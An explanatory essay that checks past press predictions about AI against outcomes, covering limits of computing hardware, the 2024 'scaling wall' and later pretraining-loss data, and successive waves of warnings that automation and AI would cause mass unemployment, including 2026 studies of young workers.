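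|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 second | A millionth of a second | Less than a thousandth of a second |
| 12 | 12 days | 1 second | Half a second |
| 18 | 32,000 years | 12 days | 6 minutes |
| 24 | 32 billion years | 32,000 years | 3 days |

With ten choices at each step, a computer that is a million times faster can plan only six steps further in the same time. In general, a computer k times faster gains log k ÷ log b steps, where b is the number of choices at each step. The last column shows the slow computer with a better method, which recognises the three actions worth considering and ignores the other seven. It finishes the 24-step problem in three days, while the fast computer with the poor method needs 32,000 years.

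Lighthill observed that chess programs played no better than amateurs, and he blamed the combinatorial explosion. This was a sound criticism of programs that relied on exhaustive search, but it was weaker as a forecast, because a few extra steps of search are sometimes all a program needs. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997 with special chips that, by Moravec's estimate, handled chess moves as fast as a general-purpose computer running at 3 million MIPS. To win, it only had to look further ahead than Kasparov could, not search every possible game.

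Hardware and methods are also hard to separate. A program can learn which choices to ignore by studying examples, but learning takes computing power. Moravec's best evidence is the history of programs that read printed text. When ordinary computers reached about 10 MIPS in the late 1980s, good programs appeared that used hand-coded rules for the parts of each letter. Above 100 MIPS, programs could learn unusual typefaces from examples. Programmers may well have thought of learning earlier, but they could not have used it on the computers they had. *A brief history of AI* (2021), a review of both AI winters, likewise attributes recent progress to both computing power and algorithms.

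Lighthill also expected researchers to abandon the robot work within 25 years. By 1998, 25 years later, experimental vans were steering themselves along roads.

### Japan's Fifth Generation project

The best test of the promise that a new kind of hardware would produce intelligent machines began in 1982, when Japan's trade ministry started a ten-year project to build "fifth generation" computers. These computers would use many processors working in parallel to draw logical conclusions from stored knowledge. The United States and Britain responded with programmes of their own.

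*Imagining the thinking machine* reports that all three efforts failed. In 1989 the Pentagon dropped its plan for a "smart truck" that could drive itself around a battlefield, according to American Heritage's *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence*. In June 1992 the New York Times headlined an article on the Japanese project "'Fifth Generation' Became Japan's Lost Generation".

The Japanese engineers did build working parallel computers, so a shortage of hardware does not fully explain the failure. Rules and logic handled everyday knowledge badly, however fast a computer applied them. The expert systems that companies bought in the same decade had similar trouble. The choice of parallel hardware looks better now than it did in 1992, because today's AI also runs on chips that do many calculations at once, though it uses them to train neural networks on examples instead of applying rules that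 people wrote.

### How much computing power does a brain need?

Moravec made the promise precise enough to check. In 1998 he estimated the computing power of a human brain and predicted that cheap computers would match it in the 2020s. He started from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because engineers had written programs that did a similar job:

1. The retina makes about a million detections of edges and movement, ten times a second.
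2. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection.
3. Matching the retina therefore takes 1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 1 billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS.
4. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it takes 1,000 × 100,000 = 100 million MIPS, or 100 trillion instructions per second.

The multiplication is correct, but scaling from the retina to the brain by volume is shaky. Moravec describes the retina as less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick, which is at most 0.05 cubic centimetres. A brain of 1,500 cubic centimetres is at least 30,000 times as large, so a ratio of 100,000 is possible. But he also gives the number of neurons as 100 million in the retina and 100 billion in the brain, a ratio of only 1,000. If he had scaled by neurons instead, his estimate for the brain would have been 1 million MIPS. The largest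 supercomputers of 1998, which he put at a few million MIPS, would already have passed it.

Moravec used chess as a second check. Deep Blue's 3 million MIPS is about a thirtieth of his figure for the brain, and he thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. He had no independent measurement of that fraction, so the agreement is weak support for his estimate. The estimate had also grown, from a trillion operations per second in the 1970s to ten trillion in his 1988 book *Mind Children* and 100 trillion in 1998.

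The prediction about speed still came true. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip that went on sale in 2022, does about 1,000 trillion 16-bit arithmetic operations per second and has 80 gigabytes of memory.

| | Moravec's brain | One H100 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 100 trillion instructions per second | About 1,000 trillion operations per second | The chip is 10 times as fast |
| Memory | 100 trillion bytes | 80 billion bytes | The brain has 1,250 times as much |

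The tenfold lead in speed overstates the chip's advantage, because a 16-bit operation does less than a general-purpose instruction and chips seldom reach their rated speed. An H100 also costs tens of thousands of dollars, while Moravec had in mind an artificial brain for about $1,000. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a video game graphics card that cost $1,599 at its 2022 launch, is a fairer test of "cheap". It performs about 83 trillion 32-bit operations per second, which is close to his figure for speed.

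Moravec was much further off on memory. He observed that computers had always had about one megabyte of memory per MIPS and assumed this would continue. But AI chips have much less memory relative to their speed, so it would take 1,250 H100s to match his estimate of the brain's memory.

Moravec thought a match in computing power would lead to a match in intelligence, though the two are not the same. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, he wrote, "The arrival of intelligent machines is paced by the growth of computing power". The economist Robin Hanson challenged him in an exchange on the journal website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (1998). Hanson asked whether progress depended on the median researcher's computer or on the most powerful one anyone had. If it was the median, he wrote, the field could speed up greatly by giving supercomputers to a few researchers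 and firing the rest.

Hanson's question exposes a gap in the argument, but AI companies have since done something like what he described, by giving fairly small teams enormous numbers of chips. Moravec had not expected anyone to pay for this, because he thought it absurd to tie up a twenty-million-dollar supercomputer to create one artificial human when real ones were so cheap. Spending matters because, as Grace (2015) explains, the date when hardware reaches the human level depends on how much people will spend, as well as on the price of computing and how much of it is needed to match the brain.

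Moravec was far-sighted in another respect. He expected large computers at a factory, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as those inside the robots, to learn from huge sets of examples. Manufacturers would then copy the results into millions of machines. Companies now train and distribute language models in much the same way. In *Mind Children* he expected machines of human intelligence by about 2028. That date has not arrived, but his forecast already looks much better than those of the critics who thought extrapolating from hardware was naive.

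### Is chip progress about to end?

Moravec's forecast depended on chips continuing to improve, and articles had been warning for decades that they would not. In the mid-1970s, Moravec recalls, experienced engineers wrote many articles saying that progress would soon end. The smallest details on a chip measured about three micrometres, barely more than the wavelength of the light that manufacturers used to print them. Engineers also worried about heat, interference between wires, and stray radiation that made memory cells lose their contents. Manufacturers then switched to shorter wavelengths, lower voltages and better insulation, and progress sped up.

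The worry returned in 1996, when scientific magazines and major national newspapers reported that progress might end within about a decade, because a new chip factory cost nearly a billion dollars and transistors would soon be so small that electrons would leak through them. Those articles were wrong too, since chips were still improving well after 2006. But Moravec does not name the articles, and he had a reason to choose alarms that proved false, because his own forecast depended on continued progress. He was also partly wrong about the remedy. He suggested exotic devices such as quantum dots as possible successors, but manufacturers mostly kept improving ordinary transistors.

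American Heritage's article, written soon after 1999, combined doubts about hardware with doubts about AI itself. It described artificial neural networks as extremely crude because they typically had thousands of neurons, while a person has more than 10 billion. It also dismissed Ray Kurzweil's forecast of superhuman machines in the early twenty-first century because it relied on the "dubious assumption that computing power must grow exponentially forever".

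Exponential growth in computing power cannot continue forever, but Kurzweil's forecast only required it to continue for a few more decades. The point about small networks was true of the networks researchers could build at the time, but much larger ones later did what those could not.

By the 2010s the warnings about chips had become more accurate. In February 2016 Nature reported that the semiconductor industry was about to stop planning around Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles about every two years. The doubling did slow, but AI researchers had already turned to graphics chips, which do many simple calculations at once, and their employers bought these chips by the thousand. The article was largely right about chips, but a reader who concluded that AI was about to run out of computing power would have been badly wrong.

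### Did AI hit a "scaling wall" in late 2024?

In November 2024, the Information, Reuters and Bloomberg reported that leading AI companies were getting smaller improvements from building larger models. Other writers soon announced that AI had hit a wall. This was an unusual story about the limits of hardware because it implied that even plentiful chips would no longer help much.

The reports mainly concerned pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Companies then use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, to teach it to solve problems and follow instructions. Outsiders could not check the claim about pretraining for two years because companies kept the relevant measurements secret. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published them in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), partly to persuade AI companies to agree on common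 safety limits.

The measure is called log-perplexity, or pretraining loss, and lower is better. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". A researcher gives the model "I really like", looks up the probability that the model assigned to "chocolate" as the next word, and takes the negative natural logarithm of that probability. The loss is the average of these values over all the words in a text. If a model typically gives the correct word a probability of 50%, its loss is −ln(0.5) ≈ 0.69.

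Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the figures for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The data cover 13 models that OpenAI had trained since GPT-3.5 and tested on samples of its own code that the models had not seen. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026, and then at a rate of about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast.

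If a model typically gives the correct word a probability of 50%, a year at the old rate would raise this to about 51%, and a year at the new rate to about 58%. Even small gains per word matter when a model writes a program, because it has to get thousands of words right in a row.

People have drawn opposite conclusions about the wall from the same chart. Raschka thinks it supports what he had said all along, that pretraining never plateaued and had only become boring compared with reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that pretraining differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later, with the larger GPT-4.5 as the exception. Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's record up to the end of 2025 more accurately, since loss was barely falling in that period, but Raschka was right that this was not a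 permanent limit.

The 2024 reports therefore had a real basis, at least at OpenAI, but it was a mistake to conclude that AI as a whole had stalled. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index, which combines many tests, had been rising almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. That faster progress began about seven months before the newspapers reported a slowdown. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) later found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributed the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

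OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss, but scored 127 and 149 for capability, according to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026). Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. A reporter who asked only about pretraining in 2024 would have missed most of the progress.

It is less clear why pretraining improved so quickly in 2026. One explanation is that AI has begun to speed up AI research. In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong commenter gw (2026) suggests a more ordinary one. OpenAI, on this account, had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once, using computing power that was already available. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described the model behind the jump, code-named Spud, as the result of two years of research.

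If gw is right, the wall was an engineering problem at one company rather than a limit of hardware. If so, pretraining progress may slow again once OpenAI has caught up. If AI is now speeding up research, progress may not slow. The faster period covers less than a year, so the chart fits both explanations.

The measurements have weaknesses. OpenAI admits that it tested the models on a small amount of text, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement, though Mowshowitz thinks this unlikely. The models also differed in how they split text into words and word fragments, which can change the score. Kaplan (2026) has since published Anthropic's curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Loss also falls over time on that curve, so the general improvement is not unique to OpenAI, but the sevenfold acceleration was measured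 only for OpenAI.

### Shortages of chips and electricity

In 2025 and 2026 the press again warned about the limits of hardware, this time about data centres rather than vacuum tubes. Be There Before's *Media trends analysis*, written for people who pitch stories to journalists, reports that coverage of scarcity around data centres more than doubled in 2026. Coverage shifted from whether companies could build enough to who would get the limited resources. Electricity received the most coverage, and water had become a political issue. These figures come from a public relations agency, so they are a rough guide to what reporters wrote about and do not replace a content analysis.

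The shortage of electricity was real. *Be There Before* describes data centres racing to secure power and utilities starting to invest $1.4 trillion over five years. In 2025 the International Energy Agency had already warned that delays in connecting data centres to the grid could hold up planned projects.

AI can keep improving during a shortage of chips or electricity. OpenAI's pretraining loss fell fastest in 2026, when press coverage of the shortages was heaviest. The shortages may have slowed progress, but anyone who expected them to stop it that year was wrong.

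One reason is that better methods get more out of the same chips. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with a typical design and a typical collection of text from each year between 2019 and 2025. They then measured how much less computing power the later methods needed to reach a given score on a set of fairly easy tests. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient.

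If the two gains multiply, a developer in 2025 needed about one forty-fourth of the computing power needed for the same result in 2019 (12 × 3.7 = 44). Chips that double in speed every two years would become only eight times as fast over the same six years. The experiment used far less computing power than companies use for their leading models, so the exact figures may not apply to those models. The experiment still supports Lighthill's view that methods matter at least as much as speed, although most of the gain came from choosing and filtering text rather than from better programs.

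Researchers cannot yet judge warnings that a shortage of electricity will hold AI back by the end of the decade. They will have to compare the computing power that companies planned to have with the amount they switched on, and check whether models improved more slowly where companies fell short.

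## What has the press said about machines taking jobs, and was it right?

Newspapers and magazines have warned of mass unemployment from machines in four main waves: around 1960, around 1980, after 2013 and since the release of ChatGPT. Total employment in the United States grew after each of the first three. Some occupations shrank drastically, however, and reporters who wrote about those were often right. The present wave is harder to judge, because total employment has held up while young people in occupations exposed to AI have fallen behind.

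### Automation in the 1950s and 1960s

In February 1961, when almost 7% of American workers were unemployed, Time ran an article called "The Automation Jobless". It reported that many experts worried less about the jobs machines had already eliminated than about whether the economy would create enough new ones. Offices and service businesses had hired many of the people who left factories, but automation was now reaching offices too.

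In March 1964 a group of economists, scientists and activists, including the chemist Linus Pauling, sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum called *The Triple Revolution*. They argued that computers and self-regulating machines would soon produce almost unlimited goods with less and less human labour. Since wages would then no longer work as a way to distribute income, they asked the government to guarantee everybody an income as a right. They gave no date for mass unemployment, but wrote as if the change had already begun.

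Congress set up a commission on automation the same year. Its members included the economist Robert Solow, the head of IBM and the leader of the car workers' union. Their 1966 report, *Technology and the American Economy*, concluded that technology eliminates "jobs, not work". They blamed high unemployment mainly on weak demand for goods and services, and the arithmetic behind this is simple:

growth in hours worked ≈ growth in output − growth in output per hour

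If output per hour rises 3% a year and total output rises only 2%, employers need about 1% fewer hours of work each year. If total output rises 5%, they need about 2% more, with the same machines. The commission still recommended that the government offer public jobs to people who could find no other work, and a minimum income to poor families.

The commission was right about total employment. Unemployment had fallen below 4% by 1966, and the number of Americans on nonfarm payrolls rose from about 58 million in 1964 to about 71 million in 1970. A tax cut and spending on the Vietnam War helped, which fits the commission's view that employment depended on demand.

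Some groups of workers did much worse. Farm employment fell from about 7 million to 3.5 million between 1950 and 1970 as tractors and harvesters spread. The number of soft-coal miners fell from about 416,000 to 169,000 in the 1950s, partly because of new machines and partly because railways and households switched to other fuels. But few occupations vanished altogether. The economist James Bessen examined about 270 occupations listed in the 1950 census and found that automation had eliminated only one of them by 2010, the lift operator.

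### Microchips and robots, 1978 to 1986

The next wave started with the microprocessor, a computer on a single chip. In March 1978 the BBC broadcast "Now the Chips Are Down", a documentary that asked what Britain would do about the jobs such chips could eliminate. The following year the union leader Clive Jenkins and his colleague Barrie Sherman published *The Collapse of Work*. When British unemployment passed three million in 1982, they seemed right. But most of the job losses came from a recession, with high interest rates and a strong pound, and by the end of the decade more people in Britain had jobs than in 1979.

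American newspapers wrote more about robots. In February 1981 the Christian Science Monitor reported on "steel collar" workers and the unions' fear of "large-scale, permanent unemployment". The head of robotics at General Motors admitted that robots would eliminate jobs, but said that without them competitors would drive the company out of the market and nobody would have a job. An official at General Electric, which sold robots, expected tens of thousands of new jobs.

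In June 1984 an article on high technology in the same newspaper referred to the 15% of the workforce "whose present jobs will disappear by 1990". American employment rose from about 105 million in 1984 to 119 million in 1990, so the forecast looks clearly wrong.

But the forecast was about existing jobs, not the total number of jobs. American manufacturers in those decades eliminated roughly 10% of their jobs in an ordinary year and created nearly as many. Over six years, 15% of all jobs probably did disappear. If so, the economy lost about 16 million of the jobs that existed in 1984 and created about 30 million others. Press forecasts of lost jobs seldom make clear whether they subtract new jobs from the losses, and only a forecast of net losses predicts mass unemployment.

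Some researchers made much smaller forecasts. In 1983 H. Allan Hunt and Timothy Hunt of the Upjohn Institute, which studies employment, estimated that robots would eliminate between 100,000 and 200,000 American jobs by 1990, at most about 1% of manufacturing employment. Even that estimate was probably too high, because they expected factories to install at least 50,000 robots by then, and factories installed only about 40,000.

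In March 1986 the Morning Call, a local newspaper in the steel region of eastern Pennsylvania, warned that people without the money or ability for college could no longer count on a decent lifetime job in a local factory. Steven Goldman, a historian at Lehigh University, told the paper to expect more people who were "essentially unemployable". Manufacturing employment in the United States held at around 17 million until 2000, then fell to under 12 million by 2010. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo attribute up to 670,000 lost jobs between 1990 and 2007 to robots. Chinese imports and the 2008 recession probably account for more of the decline. The Morning Call was right about factory workers' prospects, but it was early, and machines were only part of the cause.

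People who think such fears are exaggerated often cite bank tellers, but the example is out of date. *Substance, Discourse, and Practice* (Barbour, Jensen and colleagues, 2023), a review of research on how people communicate about automation, repeats it from the economist David Autor. As cash machines spread across the United States, they took over one of the tellers' tasks, and each branch needed fewer tellers. Branches became cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them, and the total number of tellers rose. But the number fell from about 550,000 in 2010 to about 350,000 in 2023, after customers began to bank on their phones and no longer needed to visit a branch.

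### Where did "47% of jobs" come from?

The wave after 2013 had a number attached to it. In *The Future of Employment* (2013), Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University estimated that 47% of American employment was at high risk of computerisation. They reached the figure as follows:

1. They took 702 occupations from an American government database that describes what each involves.
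2. With a group of machine learning researchers, they picked 70 occupations and labelled each one as automatable or not. The test was whether computer-controlled equipment of the day could do the job's tasks, given enough data.
3. They chose nine features of work that they thought hard for machines, such as manual dexterity, originality and negotiation.
4. A statistical model learned from the 70 labels how these features related to automatability, then gave every one of the 702 occupations a probability.
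5. They added up the number of people in occupations with a probability above 70%. These came to 47% of all workers.

The 47% is therefore a share of workers in occupations that passed a threshold, based on a few experts' judgements of 70 occupations. It describes what machines might be able to do. Frey and Osborne wrote that they made no attempt to estimate how many jobs employers would actually automate, which would also depend on wages, regulation and public resistance. They did not count new jobs. Their timescale was "perhaps a decade or two" from an unspecified starting point.

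In many headlines and summaries, the press left out these conditions and told readers that robots would take nearly half of all jobs within twenty years. This turned a claim about what machines could do into a prediction of unemployment. The paper contributed to the confusion by describing the workers as "at risk".

Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn published the best-known reply, *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* (2016). They used a survey in which workers described their own tasks, which let them account for differences between people in the same occupation. They estimated how those tasks related to Frey and Osborne's probabilities, then calculated a new probability for each worker. With the same 70% threshold, only 9% of American jobs were at high risk. A later OECD study with a similar approach found 14% across 32 countries.

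Bookkeeping clerks show how the estimate could fall so far. Frey and Osborne gave the occupation a 98% probability of automation, so every bookkeeper counted as high-risk. But in the survey, only 24% of bookkeepers worked with neither teamwork nor face-to-face contact. Suppose, using invented figures, the model gives these bookkeepers a probability of 90% and the others 60%.

| | Occupation-based | Task-based |
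|---|---|---|
| Probability for 24 solitary bookkeepers | 98% | 90% |
| Probability for 76 other bookkeepers | 98% | 60% |
| Average probability | 98% | 67% |
| Bookkeepers above the 70% threshold | 100 of 100 | 24 of 100 |

The average probability falls by about a third, but the headline number falls by three-quarters because 76 people have dropped just below the threshold. So the gap between 47% and 9% exaggerates how much the two teams disagreed about what machines could do. Frey and Osborne also objected that the critics' model used personal characteristics, such as education, which have no bearing on whether a machine can do a task. Neither estimate is a forecast of how many workers will lose their jobs.

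By late 2026, 13 years after the paper, nothing like the popular version had happened. About 144 million Americans were employed in September 2013. *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027* (Carbonaro, 2026) puts unemployment in November 2026 at 6.9 million, or 4.0% of the labour force. That implies a labour force of about 172 million (6.9 million ÷ 0.04), of whom roughly 166 million had jobs. Employment has grown by about 15% so far, although "a decade or two" does not end until 2033.

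Lorry driving is a good test of the press's own predictions. In September 2016 the Los Angeles Times ran the headline "Robots could replace 1.7 million American truckers in the next decade". That decade is over, and driverless lorries remained rare. The number of heavy-lorry drivers in the United States rose from about 1.6 million in 2013 to more than 2 million in 2023.

Frey and Osborne's ranking of occupations has also proved only partly right. They put the probability that bank tellers' work could be automated at 98%, and the number of tellers did fall. But they gave applications software developers and writers only about 4%, because they expected originality to be hard to automate. Language models now do a great deal of programming and writing.

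### How often did the press say that robots would take jobs?

Press interest in the subject peaked soon after the 47% estimate. Cools, Van Gorp and Opgenhaffen (2022), in *Where exactly between utopia and dystopia?*, ran a topic model on 10,089 articles about AI and automation in the New York Times and the Washington Post from 1985 to 2020. Work was the most prominent of their ten topics, and coverage of it peaked at 383 articles in 2016. They had discarded more than two-thirds of their longer articles as duplicates, so the yearly counts may be imprecise.

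A count of articles about work does not show how many predicted that machines would take jobs. To see how the two newspapers treated the subject, Cools and colleagues read every tenth article, 1,039 in all, and sorted passages into ten frames. The "Helping hand" frame, in which machines assist people, was prominent in coverage of work. "Shortcoming", in which the technology disappoints, appeared 51 times, and "Conflict" 46. Like Fast and Horvitz, they found more optimism than pessimism overall.

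Their categories are a poor guide to warnings about jobs. They use lost jobs as an example of two frames, "Kasparov syndrome" and "Frankenstein monster", which also cover people losing control of machines. An article about a parcel depot replacing its staff with machines could therefore fall into the same category as one about a robot uprising. The end of paid work also appears in their most hopeful frame, "Gate to heaven", where people no longer need jobs because machines do everything. They also don't report any measure of agreement between coders.

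Ndulue (2019), in *How the US Media Covers the Future of Work*, looked for warnings that machines would take jobs. The Ford Foundation commissioned the study from Media Cloud, a project that collects online news. Ndulue searched American news from 2018 for articles that combined terms such as "robot" or "algorithm" with terms such as "jobs" or "workforce", then added matching pages that those articles linked to. Of the 30,167 stories this produced, from 3,094 sources, fewer than 2% (about 600) had a sentence containing "robots" and "jobs" together with "take", "steal" or "destroy".

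This test is narrow and would miss a phrase like "automation could wipe out half of all positions", which the longer word list that Imbrie and colleagues used for their "World Without Work" frame might catch. But Vicsek and colleagues' human coders also found that warnings of massive job losses were rare. The typical article about AI or automation at work did not predict mass unemployment.

Ndulue found that most of the stories that other outlets linked to most often emphasised automation and its effects on jobs, and concluded that a small part of the coverage had most of the influence. This may be right, and would explain why so many people remember the press saying little else, but the top ten stories support it only partly. They include a forecast by the consultancy Gartner that AI would create more jobs than it eliminated, and a Wall Street Journal article about restaurants that bought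 robots because they could not find staff. Only one title, about Bill Gates's proposal to tax robots, describes a robot taking somebody's job. Links also show what journalists and bloggers cited, which may differ from what the public read.

The press has also presented the replacement of workers as good news. In *Automating Essential Work*, Shorey and Rodriguez (2025) searched for every American newspaper and magazine article about automation in recycling plants from March 2014 to February 2024, and found 82 relevant ones. Sorting recycling is dirty, dangerous and badly paid, and managers struggle to fill the jobs; one Minnesota plant could fill only about 15 of its 20 positions. Reporters therefore treated machines that reduced the need for workers as a solution. When High Point, North Carolina, upgraded its plant, an official suggested that seven vacancies might no longer need filling,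 and a later article presented saving more than $100,000 on labour in a year as a success.

Coverage of recycling machines became more optimistic when it turned to AI. Early articles described conveyor belts, magnets and optical sorters that jammed and depended on workers to remove plastic bags. From 2017, articles described robots with AI that would learn, improve and eventually sort more accurately than people, and they said less about failures. Technology company executives appeared as sources only from 2017. None of the 82 articles quoted a worker who sorts recycling. The closest they came to a worker's opinion of the machines was a claim by an engineering executive at a robotics company that custodians were "fans" of its smart bin.

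Shorey and Rodriguez relied on close reading and discussion and give no agreement scores, but anyone can check whether an article quotes a sorter. When articles leave sorters out, readers miss useful information, because the people who clear the jams know how much work the machine really saves. The omission also affects who counts as a victim. In 2023 the New York Times mentioned in passing that everyone had expected robots to take over jobs such as sorting recycling, then focused on artists, whom it quoted, because generative AI now threatened them too.

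### Have young workers lost jobs to AI since ChatGPT?

The current wave of coverage reversed the usual order by describing office workers and graduates as at risk before manual workers. In May 2025 Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, told Axios that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years, which means by May 2030 at the latest. Axios called this a "white-collar bloodbath".

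Larry Fink, head of the investment company BlackRock, gave a warning that economists could check sooner. He worried that the graduates of 2026 might face their highest unemployment rate in years, even without a recession. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, quote him beside Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who called talk of AI reducing jobs "complete nonsense". Both men have large investments in AI, so their interests do not explain why they disagree.

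Several American studies report that AI may already have harmed young workers. The most widely discussed, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), uses ADP payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. It ranks occupations by how much of the work a language model could in principle do, then compares employment in the more and less exposed ones. Two Census Bureau working papers, *You're (not) Hired* (2026) and *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), report losses among young workers in exposed industries and graduates in exposed subjects. Evidence against such harm comes from Fairlie and Wu, who used a national household survey, and from a large Danish study by Humlum and Vestergaard (summarised in the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Bottom Rung*), which linked workers' use of AI to official records of their pay and hours.

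| Study | Group | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Ages 22–25 in exposed occupations, November 2022 to June 2026 | Employment 19% lower than if it had kept pace with less exposed peers |
| *You’re (not) Hired* | Ages 22–24 in the most exposed industries, 10 quarters after ChatGPT's release | Employment down 12% |
| *Graduating into Disruption* | New graduates in the most exposed subjects | Initial employment down 5 percentage points, earnings down 13% |
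| Fairlie and Wu | All recent graduates aged 22–25, summer 2026 | No significant rise in unemployment |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | All ages in the ADP sample, November 2022 to June 2026 | Employment up 6% overall and 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations |
| Foundation for American Innovation, on the Danish study | 25,000 people in 11 exposed occupations | No effect on earnings or hours |

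The 19% is a relative decline. Employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10% in the less exposed ones. Employment in the more exposed group was therefore 0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81 of what it would have been if it had kept pace with the less exposed group, or 19% lower. This does not mean that 19% of these workers lost their jobs.

Some of the gap may come from young people choosing or finding different work, which can create a large gap without a jump in unemployment. If there were 100 young workers in exposed occupations and 100 in others, and ten who would have become programmers became electricians instead, the groups would number 90 and 110. The gap would be 18%, although nobody would be unemployed. The real groups differ in size, so this is only an illustration. Total employment of this age group in the ADP sample fell by only about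 2%, though every older group grew.

Graduates' moves into lower-paying work also help to explain why the studies differ. A computer science graduate who takes a job in a café is not working in an exposed occupation, but Fairlie and Wu count her as employed. *Graduating into Disruption* attributes part of the fall in earnings to such moves. Fairlie and Wu also checked for hidden unemployment by adding graduates who wanted a job but were not searching for one. This raised the unemployment rate by nearly two percentage points, but the wider measure did not rise significantly in 2026 either. Fink's fear for that summer did not come true, though a household survey contains too few recent graduates to rule out a modest effect.

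It is harder to tell whether AI caused the gap. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the gap remained when they left out technology companies and computer occupations, and when they allowed for interest rates and remote work. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks outright rather than to help with them. A general slump in those occupations would not explain why experienced workers in them had no comparable gap.

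There is also substantial evidence against AI as the main cause. The gap shrinks when the researchers allow for differences in education between occupations, some of it began before ChatGPT, and it is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary of their paper, the three economists add that estimates adjusted for each company's overall hiring have become more sensitive to technical choices. *You're (not) Hired* estimates that interest rates may explain up to a quarter of the relative decline it measured. It also finds that hiring fell immediately after ChatGPT's release, which is suspiciously fast because few employers could have reorganised work around a chatbot within months.

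The gap is probably widening, though less than a reader of successive headlines might think. The first version of the ADP study reported a 13% decline, a later one 16% and the latest 19%. The first two figures adjust for changes at each company, but the third does not. Measured the same way throughout, the gap grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026. At that rate it would reach about 36% by May 2030. This is a weak check on Amodei's forecast, because the gap does not measure how many jobs were eliminated and a straight-line projection does not account for improvements in AI.

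Most of the studies agree that employers are hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing more, although some managers have attributed layoffs to AI. The studies disagree about which job seekers are affected. *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak, 2026) reports that unemployed people in occupations exposed to AI are taking longer to find work. The San Francisco Fed's *Young Workers’ Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure* summarises research that found little change for unemployed people, but fewer people going straight into a job from outside the workforce, as many students do.

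Newspapers that look only at layoffs or the unemployment rate could therefore miss the damage. In *1m+ missing jobs*, Irwin and Brown (2026) reported for Axios that the United States had about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if growth had continued at its 2005–2019 rate. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. They wrote near the top that AI "may be to blame", then warned that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom might also have contributed. Unlike the 700,000 decline, the 1.5 million shortfall depends on assuming that the earlier growth would have continued.

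Researchers at the Budget Lab at Yale checked whether workers across the economy were moving between occupations unusually fast. Their Brookings article, *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*, reported broad stability over the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. Their June 2026 update still found no connection between AI use and changes in employment or unemployment, according to Traders Union's *U.S. labor market sees limited AI job disruption, Yale analysis finds*.

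The latest monthly figures are mixed. American employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when economists had expected a gain of about 90,000. PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) adds that officials removed 78,000 jobs from the totals for September and October. Yet unemployment was 4.0%, down from 4.5% a year earlier. An economist quoted by Carbonaro explains that with an ageing workforce and lower immigration, the country needs fewer new jobs to keep unemployment low. Low unemployment is therefore good evidence against mass joblessness, but weaker evidence that employers want as many workers as before.

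Some recent reporting has summarized the research accurately. NPR's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) reported in August that graduates blamed AI for their trouble finding work but that economists were less certain. That was much closer to the evidence than either "bloodbath" or "complete nonsense".

### Are past false alarms good evidence about AI?

Economists who doubt that AI will cause mass unemployment often point out that people have feared it before and been wrong. Past experience deserves weight because it shows how economies adjust. When a machine takes over a task, the product gets cheaper, customers buy more of it or spend the savings elsewhere, and workers move to tasks that machines cannot do. Farm workers could move to factories and their children to offices because people can learn almost any kind of work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues attribute continued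 employment and rising wages in earlier waves of automation to this "generality of human capability".

An AI system that does most cognitive tasks could weaken that explanation, because it may also be able to do any new kinds of office work that companies invent. None of the machines behind the earlier alarms could do this. For example, a robot that welded car doors could not compete with a former welder for a job in sales.

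The number of past alarms is also small. If a forecaster knows only that a type of event failed to happen on three occasions, Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for such cases, gives a (0 + 1) ÷ (3 + 2) = 20% chance that it will happen next time. Including nineteenth-century alarms would lower this figure, but they belong in the count only if the steam loom and the language model are comparable threats to jobs, which is disputed.

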